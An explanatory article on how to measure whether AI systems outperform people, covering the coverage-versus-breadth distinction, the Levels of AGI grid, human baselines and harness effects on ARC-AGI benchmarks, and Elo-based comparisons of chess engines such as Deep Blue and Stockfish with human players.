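# Measuring how widely AI systems outperform people, from chess and Go to mathematics, programming and writing

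## What it means to call an AI system superhuman, and broadly so

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it performs that task better than every human, under stated conditions. People also use weaker standards, such as better than most people or better than most experts, and often report a result that meets one standard as if it met another. Chess is the usual example of the full standard. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have since improved so much that no human can expect to beat the best of them.

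An engine is a narrow system, one built for a single task or a family of closely related tasks. Carlini (2023) writes in *Playing chess with large language models* that until September 2023, anyone who wanted a machine-learning model that was good at chess had to explicitly specify the eight-by-eight board, the pieces, how each one moved and the goal, and then train the model by having it play against itself.

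A general-purpose model, by contrast, is meant for many kinds of task without retraining. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write programs or hold a conversation. Leading systems of this kind have reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They are much weaker at chess. When eight of them played a tournament in August 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human player, estimated the winner's Elo rating at about 1,200, compared with his own peak of 2,882, according to The Federal's *OpenAI vs Grok vs Gemini in world's first AI chess tournament*. Newer models play better, but a chess engine running on a phone would still beat them easily.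 The top model on one leaderboard listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) was rated 1,869 in April 2026, though against a different pool of opponents.

One computer plays chess so well that no human can beat it, and a different one does olympiad mathematics. Whether "AI" is superhuman, and how broadly, therefore depends on what the speaker means by "AI".

### Three claims that sound alike

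Someone who says that AI has overtaken people may be making any of these claims:

- Some AI system is superhuman at a particular task (the single-task claim).
- For each of many tasks, there is some AI system that is superhuman at it (the coverage claim).
- One AI system is superhuman at many tasks (the breadth claim).

The coverage claim is that for each task, some AI system outperforms people, while the breadth claim is that some AI system outperforms people at each task. They are easy to confuse because they differ only in the order of "each" and "some". The coverage claim can be true without the breadth claim if different systems outperform people at different tasks and no single system does so at all of them.

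For a given list of tasks, a system's breadth is the share on which it passes the chosen human standard, here "better than every human". Coverage is the share on which at least one system passes. The broadest system can never score higher than coverage, because every task it passes also counts towards coverage, and it may score far lower. Suppose the list is chess, Go and predicting the shape of a protein. The engine Stockfish passes on chess, and specialised programs pass on Go. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, and *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates it above the level of the world's top scientists at this task. Coverage is therefore three out of three, while Stockfish and AlphaFold each have a breadth of one out of three. For this list, it is true that some AI system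 outperforms every human on each task, but false that a single system does so on all three.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with two tasks. At the end of 2024, one system could write a new bedtime story every day with your children as the main characters and another could beat anyone alive at Go, but no single system could do both.

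The count can change depending on what "one system" means. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned to play chess and Go at a level no human can match. Its developers used one learning method for both games but trained a separate network for each. AlphaZero scores two out of three on the list above if the method counts as the system, but only one if each trained network does. A program could even score three out of three just by recognising the type of problem and passing it on: chess positions to Stockfish, Go positions to a Go engine, and amino-acid sequences to AlphaFold. Building it would require no new progress in chess, Go or biology. Such a bundle is fine as a product, but it is not evidence of general ability, because it fails on any task its builder did not think of. Morris and colleagues would address this by including the ability to learn new skills among the tasks, arguing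 that no one can prepare a system for every possible use.

The same difficulty arises with every general-purpose model, because nobody tests a model bare. A harness, the software around a model during a test, gives it instructions, memory and tools. A model whose harness lets it run Stockfish plays chess exactly as well as Stockfish does. Even without such help the harness can decide results. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tested language models by having them play games, one group of models lost only through failures to follow instructions: they made too many invalid actions or took too many turns of conversation. Those defeats say something about the models, but not much about their grasp of chess strategy. The problem is general enough that researchers have built shared harnesses to deal with it. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe one, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard,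 that runs systems through the same software on nine benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems.)

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This is a claim about breadth because it concerns one model and more than one domain. But it doesn't name the domains or the people used for comparison, so readers can't calculate the share of domains in which the model outperforms people or compare its results with a human score. The claim could be true whether the model excels in two domains or two hundred. The same review found that the model could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what its user wanted, which is consistent with Brown's claim.

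### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known scheme for separating depth from breadth. They were classifying artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they describe loosely as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. There are many rival definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a definition that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Morris and colleagues drew a grid instead of setting a single threshold. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems, which have a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which have a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

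| Level | Human standard | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
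| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | None (this cell is "artificial superintelligence") |

A Level 0, for software without AI, sits below these. Level 4 was "Virtuoso" in the original version.

Stockfish is better than everyone at one task, chess, so it is Level 5 and narrow. Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT, as it stood in September 2023, Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT was rated Emerging AGI. A system could therefore qualify as Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think fits most older definitions of AGI, without being superhuman at anything.

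The percentiles compare a system with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill in question. For English writing, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. Dropping the word "skilled" sets a much lower standard, because the median chess player is far better at chess than the median adult, who may not know the rules. Writers often drop it. Cuéllar and colleagues, summarising the grid, describe the thresholds simply as the portion of people that a system outperforms. Morris and colleagues make the same mistake themselves when they justify the Expert rating of the image generator DALL-E 2 by saying that its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people cannot draw, and the grid's own rule requires a comparison with people who have that skill.

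Placement near the top of the grid is also unsettled. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, at Level 4, while Cuéllar and colleagues cite the same grid but call AlphaGo superhuman. Morris and colleagues describe their assignments as approximate and give no reason for this one. There is a case for the lower rating, because beating one champion in one match is weaker evidence of superhuman skill than beating everyone every time.

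The larger gap in the scheme is that it doesn't define "most tasks". Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they have not decided which tasks belong on the list, what proportion of them a system must master, or whether some are compulsory. The proportion alone can change a model's rating. On a list of ten tasks, a model might be Superhuman at two, Expert at four, Competent at two and Emerging at two. It would then be Expert or better on six tasks and Competent or better on eight. If "most" means more than half, the model is an Expert AGI. If it means three quarters, the model is a Competent AGI. If it means nine tenths, the model is an Emerging AGI, the same rating as ChatGPT in 2023.

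The choice of tasks can also change a model's rating. Suppose chess is one of the two Superhuman tasks, and whoever maintains the list replaces it with seven separate board games, at all of which the model is superhuman. The model then reaches Expert on 12 tasks out of 16, and the three-quarters rule promotes it from Competent to Expert. Morris and colleagues suspect that the right proportion is very high but short of 100 per cent, since individual people are also inconsistent across tasks and we still count them as generally intelligent. That seems reasonable, but it leaves whoever writes the test to choose the exact proportion. They also write "a wide range" of tasks in the column heading but "most" of them in the text, and a wide range can be well short of a majority. The difference matters in practice. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's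 technical plans for preventing severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) focus on preparing for Level 4 general systems, and they use the "wide range" version.

Any placement of a 2026 model in the general column is an informed guess. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) repeats the Emerging AGI rating for systems of about 2024, but models have improved a great deal since then. Morris and colleagues wrote that an unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tasks, which they did not supply. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which uses their framework, finds that existing tests still miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

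### What is hard for people and what is hard for machines

Outperforming people on a few very difficult tasks does not show that an AI system is broadly superhuman. A person who can solve olympiad problems can also count the chairs in a photograph, but the same can't be assumed of a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic statement of this problem in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he observed that getting computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts is comparatively easy, while giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is very hard. He attributed this to evolution. Seeing and moving feel effortless to us because hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it laboriously and not especially well. How difficult we find a task is therefore a poor guide to how much computation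 it requires. This observation is usually called Moravec's paradox, but it does not establish that any task will remain beyond machines.

Today's general-purpose models fit the pattern in part. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged" because they give expert-level answers in mathematics and science but have trouble with simpler things, such as counting the objects in a picture, working out how things are arranged in space, and recovering from a small mistake in a long task. In a September 2026 test called DrivingBench, three researchers connected GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 to the steering, accelerator and brakes of a Toyota Corolla and asked each to drive a course of about 150 metres marked out in a car park. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină*, only Astra finished, on its second attempt, at an average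 of about 1.5 kilometres an hour, and most of the other runs ended before the first bend. The models mainly struggled to see where the lane of cones went. None of them was built for driving, and purpose-built systems do far better, so the test is evidence of how broad these three models' abilities are but reveals little about how well AI can drive.

Chess shows the same thing without involving the physical world. A person who plays a respectable opening can be assumed to know how the pieces move. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), language models chose reasonable moves in familiar positions but also played illegal moves, most often in the positions least like those they were likely to have seen in training. The engine Lc0 made no illegal moves in the same positions. A language model with the same rating as a human player therefore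 does not necessarily have all the skills that come with that rating in people.

The grid's general column covers only non-physical tasks, because Morris and colleagues hold that physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required for it. This choice is defensible, but it excludes much of what Moravec was talking about. It also means that a system could reach the top cell, artificial superintelligence, without being able to clear a table.

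### The order of work

Testing a claim of broad superhuman ability takes six steps. Their order matters because testers who have already seen the scores can tailor their choices to fit them.

1. Fix the system. Name the version of the model, the harness and the tools, and say whether separately trained copies count as one system.
2. Choose the human comparison: everyone, people with the skill, or the best specialists, and with how much time and what help.
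3. Choose what scores the result. Checkmate settles a game of chess and a proof checker can settle a theorem, but a short story needs readers, who disagree.
4. Measure each domain separately, including the easy tasks that nobody would think of setting a person.
5. Combine the results, with the list of domains, the weight of each and the passing standard all written down beforehand.
6. Only then draw conclusions about the future, such as when one system might pass on most of the list.

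## Choosing the human comparison and the test conditions

Once testers have chosen the system, they have to decide which people to compare it with and how much time, money and help each side may have, and either decision can change which side does better.

### Which people

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. Four academic radiologists annotated a set of test images, and the network's F1 score was higher than their average. F1 combines precision, the share of X-rays marked as pneumonia that show it, with recall, the share of pneumonia cases that get marked. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a program can't score well just by marking every image or hardly any.

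The 2017 result supports the claim that CheXNet outperformed the average of a small group of experts at one part of their job. Whether that makes it superhuman depends on which humans it is compared with. It was certainly better than the typical adult, who can't read a chest X-ray. It was also better than the average radiologist, if four academics are a fair sample of the profession. The result doesn't show whether it was better than the best radiologist. Beating an average doesn't even guarantee beating most of the group: if three radiologists scored 0.45 and the fourth 0.25, their average would be 0.40, and a program scoring 0.42 would beat it while losing to three of the four. A team would be even harder to beat, since two radiologists who discuss the images they disagree on can catch each other's mistakes.

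A team can far outperform an individual. The puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, test how well a solver learns a new rule. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave the 800 public puzzles to 1,729 people, with about ten people trying each. On the harder half, the evaluation set, the average success rate was 64.2 per cent within three attempts, but 98.8 per cent of those puzzles were solved by at least one person. A program that solved 80 per cent would therefore score well above the typical participant but well below a group of ten, provided the group could recognise the right answer when one member found it.

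The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. A hospital considering letting software read X-rays at night needs to know how it compares with whoever would otherwise be on duty. Testing a claim that AI has surpassed human ability requires a comparison with the best people at the task, working together if they normally do.

A random sample is unlikely to include the world's best performers. If a system outscores all of ten randomly chosen adults, a statistician can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 26 per cent of adults would beat it. With 500 people the limit falls to 0.6 per cent, which is still tens of millions of people worldwide. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* therefore proposes reporting the percentage of a sample that a system outperforms, and notes that the uncertainty around a sample's top score is difficult to quantify. Testing the full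 superhuman standard requires finding the best performers, which is easy in chess, where tournaments have already ranked the players, but hard for most kinds of work.

### Strength and cost

Performance and cost are separate measurements, and a system can be far ahead of people on one and far behind on the other. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was an example in December 2024, when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested a preview version on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 solved 75.7 per cent when it generated six candidate solutions per puzzle, at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5 per cent when it generated 1,024. Some accounts put the second run at about $3,000 a puzzle, but ARC Prize has revised its estimate to follow OpenAI's price list and now gives $4,560. It had paid people roughly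 $5 a puzzle, so o3's best score cost about 900 times as much as human work.

Writers at first compared that 87.5 per cent with a human average of about 75 per cent, which came from the wrong set of puzzles. LeGris and colleagues had measured 76.2 per cent on the easier training set and 64.2 per cent on the evaluation set. Using the lower figure widens o3's lead, but the comparison is still inexact because o3 earned its 87.5 per cent on unpublished puzzles that those participants never saw. On the public evaluation set, which both attempted, o3 scored 91.5 per cent and the participants averaged 64.2 per cent.

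The number of attempts also affects the score. The participants got three tries at each puzzle and learned after each one whether they were right. LeGris and colleagues also report success rates of 60.2 per cent after two attempts and 47.8 per cent after one. The same people therefore score 16 points higher on the same puzzles with three attempts than with one, a rule rarely included in headlines. Preparation differed too, since OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, whereas the participants had worked through one tutorial example.

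Even so, o3 was stronger than most people, though it was very expensive and fell well short of the best human scores. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online analysis of how ARC Prize reports human scores, notes that two people attempted an earlier private set of 100 puzzles and scored 97 and 98 per cent.

The cost has since fallen so much that any statement about relative cost needs a date. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at 17 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi's review of the model. That is about 27,000 times cheaper than o3's best run, and much cheaper than a person.

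The comparison also needs a definition of human cost. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 for a session of five puzzles, or $2 each, less than half ARC Prize's rate. The figure is far lower if only the brain's energy counts. ARC Prize later estimated that 90 minutes of thinking uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity. An employer would compare wages with the model's retail price, while a researcher interested in the efficiency of brains and computers would compare the energy each uses. Comparing a person's energy with a model's retail price is inconsistent, because the price also has to cover hardware and staff.

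### Harnesses and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grid puzzles but made them harder. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, replaced them with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

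The score measures how economically a player learns. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline (h actions) by the number of actions the AI took (a), and squares the result:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Unfinished levels earn nothing, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best model when the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

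Six months later the same benchmark gave two very different results for a single model:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7%, for $26,100 | 99.9%, for $18,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3%, for $24,200 | 100.0%, for $4,100 |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the second from the ARC Prize statement that Zvi quotes. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, confirms the 100 per cent figure.

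The two harnesses differ in what information they carry from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness keeps notes that the model saves, but the private reasoning behind each move is lost unless the model writes it down. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and condenses the history when the conversation grows too long.

OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced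 about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with its finding. Astra scored 96.7 per cent using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

Comparing scores across harnesses therefore exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. Readers of ARC Prize's list of results could make the same mistake, because it shows both models in one column without marking the change of harness.

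The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, because someone playing these games remembers what she was thinking a move ago without having to write it down. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for ranking models, because it treats every company's model alike, but now reports results from both. The usual objection to an elaborate harness is that its designers have put their own knowledge of the task into it, and ARC Prize found a clear case. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built, but in another game it scored zero with or without it. The adapter contains nothing specific to the games, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products. A further harness, which let Astra write and run its own programs, is harder to defend as a match for the human conditions, because ARC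 Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so a score of 100 per cent means roughly that the model was at least as economical as a typical successful player. On a discussion forum, momom2 objected that the scoring prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance, and the cap does hide any improvement beyond 100 per cent. That improvement is visible in the raw action counts. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. A claim that a model beat every tester would have to use the fewest actions that any tester needed on each level, which ARC Prize also recorded.

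People were still cheaper. The table's prices cover 55 unpublished games, so GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $75 a game in its cheaper run. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. People succeeded 42 per cent of the time on the public games, and at that rate a finished game costs about $35. The unpublished games are harder, so a finished one would cost more.

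### How good is the human baseline?

ARC Prize's headline human figures are 98 per cent for ARC-AGI-1 and 100 per cent for each of its successors. These figures measure different things and are not on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Headline figure | What it records | How typical participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | One person's score on 100 private puzzles | 64% of the public evaluation puzzles, in three attempts |
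| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | At least two people solved each puzzle, at least in part | About 53% or lower |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | At least two people finished each game | Finished 42% of attempts at the public games |

The ARC-AGI-2 estimate comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. In the set used to test AI models, nine or ten people tried each puzzle and about 4.8, on average, solved it. A model that scored 53 per cent would match the average participant, but would look half as good as people beside the headline figure of 100 per cent. The 42 per cent for ARC-AGI-3 is calculated from the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts. OpenAI estimates from the same game records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent under the benchmark's scoring rule. "100 per cent solvable by humans" is true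 in ARC Prize's sense, but many readers will take it to mean that an ordinary person scores 100 per cent.

Small samples weaken even the claim that a task is solvable. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of about ten testers finished it. If only one person in ten could finish a game, it would still have about a 26 per cent chance of passing with ten random testers. ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games, so many could have passed by chance. Small samples can also make a solvable puzzle look unsolvable. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge this about the few puzzles that none of their participants solved, since ten failures don't prove that a puzzle is beyond everyone.

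The way participants are recruited determines which people the average score represents. LeGris and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and a quarter of the people assigned to the evaluation set left before finishing. The true average would be 55.9 per cent if all the missing answers were wrong and 68.9 per cent if they were all right, so a model that scored 62 per cent could be above or below the average person. ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in person at a centre in San Francisco, which makes dropping out less likely but limits the sample to people who could get there. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school.

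People also need a reason to try. *ChatBench* (2025) compared a pilot study that paid nothing for correct answers with another that paid ten cents for each. Average accuracy was higher in the paid pilot for 19 of 27 combinations of questions, models and ways of answering, some of which involved help from a chatbot. This is modest evidence, because 27 coin tosses would produce 19 or more heads about one time in forty, and the combinations are not independent.

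A badly designed incentive can lower scores. ARC Prize gave its testers 90 minutes and paid them $5 for each ARC-AGI-3 game they finished. Testers could therefore earn the most by quickly abandoning hard games to look for easy ones, and some did. ARC Prize attributed this to a misunderstanding of the incentive and excluded their sessions. It also didn't count sessions of 30 actions or fewer as attempts. Both choices are reasonable, and both make people look better. The payments also favoured the machine by rewarding testers for finishing a game but not for using few actions, so those who wanted to move fast could click freely. People who were paid to use few actions might have set a tougher baseline for Astra to beat.

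Tests seldom give people and AI systems fully equal instructions, though this is the easiest condition to state. In ARC-AGI-3, both received the same short prompt, but people saw coloured pictures while models received the grid as text. ARC Prize stopped people after 30 minutes and models after five times the baseline number of actions. Researchers can find out how much such differences matter by varying them. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested models on ARC-type puzzles presented as text and as images, at several levels of reasoning effort, with and without programming tools.

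Readers can judge these choices only if the testers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also recommends reporting any differences between the human and AI tests and, if there is no human baseline, explaining why and providing another point of reference. ARC Prize does well by this standard, and has published recordings of the human attempts at its public games.

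Many benchmarks have poor human baselines. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticised language-understanding tests for estimating their human baselines vaguely and then treating them as a fixed bar to clear. On GLUE, one of these tests, the human baseline had fallen to 23rd place in the ranking. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found benchmarks that claimed to measure human-like performance without collecting any data from humans. It also put questions from several common tests to people, whose answers often disagreed with the official ones. A model can outscore people on such a test by matching the answer key, even on questions where many people disagree with it.

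### When people can't grade the work

Even a perfect sample of experts doesn't help if experts also have to grade the answers and the system knows better than they do. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that human grading stops working just as a system overtakes the graders. He uses "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans, a higher bar than narrowly beating them all. In his example, chess grandmasters could have graded a program's moves in 1970, and for decades their grades would have ranked programs correctly. By the late 1990s the moves they preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been worthless.

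When experts write a test's answer key, any answer that differs from theirs counts as an error, even if the experts are wrong. Suppose they write the key for 100 scans and get five wrong. A program that copies the experts scores 100, while a program that is always right scores 95. CheXNet's test had this limitation because radiologists had annotated the images. It could show that a program agreed with radiologists, but not that it had found a disease they had all missed.

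Manheim's argument is sound for tasks where human opinion is the only standard. How far it applies to other tasks depends on whether results can be judged by another standard, and there are four possible ones.

**Opponents.** Chess programs play one another, and the Elo ratings from these games keep rising long after humans can no longer follow the reasons for the moves. According to Manheim, this method showed that programs took about a decade after Deep Blue to become overwhelmingly better than the best human players. But it requires a contest with a clear winner, which diagnosis and architecture lack. Testers can invent a contest, such as a debate between two systems, but if a person has to judge it, the result again depends on what that person can evaluate.

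**Checkable proofs.** Checking a mathematical proof is usually much easier than finding it. If an AI system proves something that mathematicians have tried and failed to prove, they can confirm that it did what they couldn't. But a valid proof doesn't show how difficult the theorem was, and some problems stay open because few people have worked on them. The difficulty of contest problems is better known, but contests have a maximum score. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* reports that AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A few people also get perfect scores, and the result can't distinguish them from a system that would find the problems trivial. Very little work outside mathematics and parts of computing can be stated as something to prove.

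People can count a self-driving car's crashes without understanding how it makes decisions. If a program reports cancer on a scan that looks clear to every radiologist, the patient's health a year later will show who was right, though Manheim worries that nobody will go back and check. Treatment recommendations are harder to test, because if doctors reject one that seems wrong to them, the patient never receives the treatment and there is no outcome to measure. Restrictions can also hide how good a system is. For example, a car that has to obey the speed limit can't demonstrate that it would be safer than a human driver at twice the speed.

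**Problems set by the AI.** *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* proposes a test in which the AI writes the questions. The AI is supposed to be obviously superintelligent if experts with all their usual tools can't answer the questions but can easily verify the answers once the AI reveals them. Readers quickly pointed out that a program with no intelligence could pass, because some problems are easy to make and hard to solve. For example, a hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and recovering the text from the string is practically impossible. A simple program can choose a random text, publish its hash and challenge the world to find the original. Everyone will fail, but anyone can verify the answer once the program reveals it.

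One suggested fix is to require that another AI be able to solve the problems without seeing the answers. This rules out the hash example, but the system under test still chooses the problems and can pick the few kinds at which it happens to excel. Success would therefore show that it outperforms people on those problems, but not how many others it could solve.

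## Measuring play in chess, Go and other games

A game's rules determine who won, but testers still have to convert wins, draws and losses into a measure of strength and check that the machine and the people played under the same rules.

### How Elo ratings work

Chess organisers compare players by Elo rating, a number calculated from game results and named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the formula predicts the higher-rated player's average score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

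expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of half a point per game. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and one rated 400 points above has 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, so a win raises the rating a lot against a much stronger opponent and very little against a weak one.

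If an engine is rated 3,650 and a human champion 2,840, the difference is 810 points, and the engine's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−810/400)), or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the champion would score about one point, from one win or two draws.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because engines and people earn their ratings in separate pools. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so each scale's zero point is arbitrary. If every engine on a list lost 200 points, the predictions for games between engines would stay the same, but the predicted score against the champion would fall to 0.97. Only games between engines and people can align the two scales, and top engines now play very few serious games against top players.

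Published ratings for Stockfish, the leading engine, differ by hundreds of points, so the size of its lead over people is much less certain than a four-digit rating suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software to turn a 200 MHz Pentium Pro* puts it at about 3,300, and Hackaday's *Pitting A Modern Chess Engine On A Pentium PC* (2026) at about 3,700. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found Stockfish 14 at 3,745 on a list that gives engines the same processor and about four seconds a move. Against the lowest-rated of these, a human champion would be expected to score seven points in 100 games, and against the highest-rated, the same champion would score half a point. Engines are still clearly stronger than people. In 2016 the engine Komodo won a four-game match against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura despite giving him extra material or extra moves at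 the start of each game.

A rating also has a margin of error. *LLM CHESS* sets out a standard method for estimating a player's rating from games against opponents whose ratings are already known. The estimate is the rating R at which the expected scores add up to the points the player actually won. If E is the expected score in each game, the standard error is

1 / √( (ln 10 / 400)² × Σ E(1 − E) )

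A game adds most to the sum when E is close to ½, and almost nothing when one player is nearly certain to win. After 100 games between equal players, the 95 per cent margin of error is still about 68 rating points either way. The method treats every game as won or lost, so the true margin is somewhat smaller when there are many draws.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov first met in Philadelphia in February 1996. The computer won the opening game, the first time a machine had beaten a reigning champion at regulation time controls, but Kasparov won three of the next five games and drew the other two (NPR, *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago*, 2026). IBM then doubled the machine's speed. The 1997 version could evaluate 200 million positions a second using 480 custom chess chips (TechSpot, *What computer system was the first to win a chess match*). It won the rematch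 with two wins, three draws and a loss.

By Elo's formula, Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of six corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points. The margin of error is about 280 points either way, or roughly 200 after allowing for the draws, so Deep Blue may have been considerably weaker than Kasparov. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, quoted in *25 years ago chess changed forever when* (2021), thinks Kasparov was probably the stronger player. Kasparov scored 6½ points to the computer's 5½ over their two matches, although combining the scores is a little unfair to Deep Blue, which was improved between the matches. More games would have helped settle who was stronger, but IBM refused another match and retired Deep Blue.

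The 1997 match therefore showed that a computer could beat the best human player over six games, but was poor evidence that the computer was unbeatable by any human. Sadler says players changed their minds in 2006, when Deep Fritz, running on fairly ordinary hardware, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

### Better software or faster hardware?

Rating lists mix two kinds of progress, since new engines usually run on new machines. In 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini separated them by running modern software on a computer of Deep Blue's era, with a 200-megahertz Pentium Pro processor and 64 megabytes of memory. He started with Crafty, an engine from 1996, then had Anthropic's model Claude add modern features to it. He also had Claude adapt Stockfish to the old processor. Tom's Hardware gives these estimated ratings:

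| Software on the Pentium Pro | 1 second a move | 10 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Crafty with modern features | not given | 3,000 |
| Stockfish, after tuning | 2,850 | 3,100 |

Stockfish reached a rating of almost 3,200 with 30 seconds a move. Carlini also tried the reverse combination, running the 1996 version of Crafty on a modern Ryzen 7 chip, and it reached only 2,600.

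Tom's Hardware doesn't give the thinking time for that last figure, and the size of the hardware gain depends on it. The new software added more points than the new chip whether the time was ten seconds (700 against 200) or one second (850 against 600).

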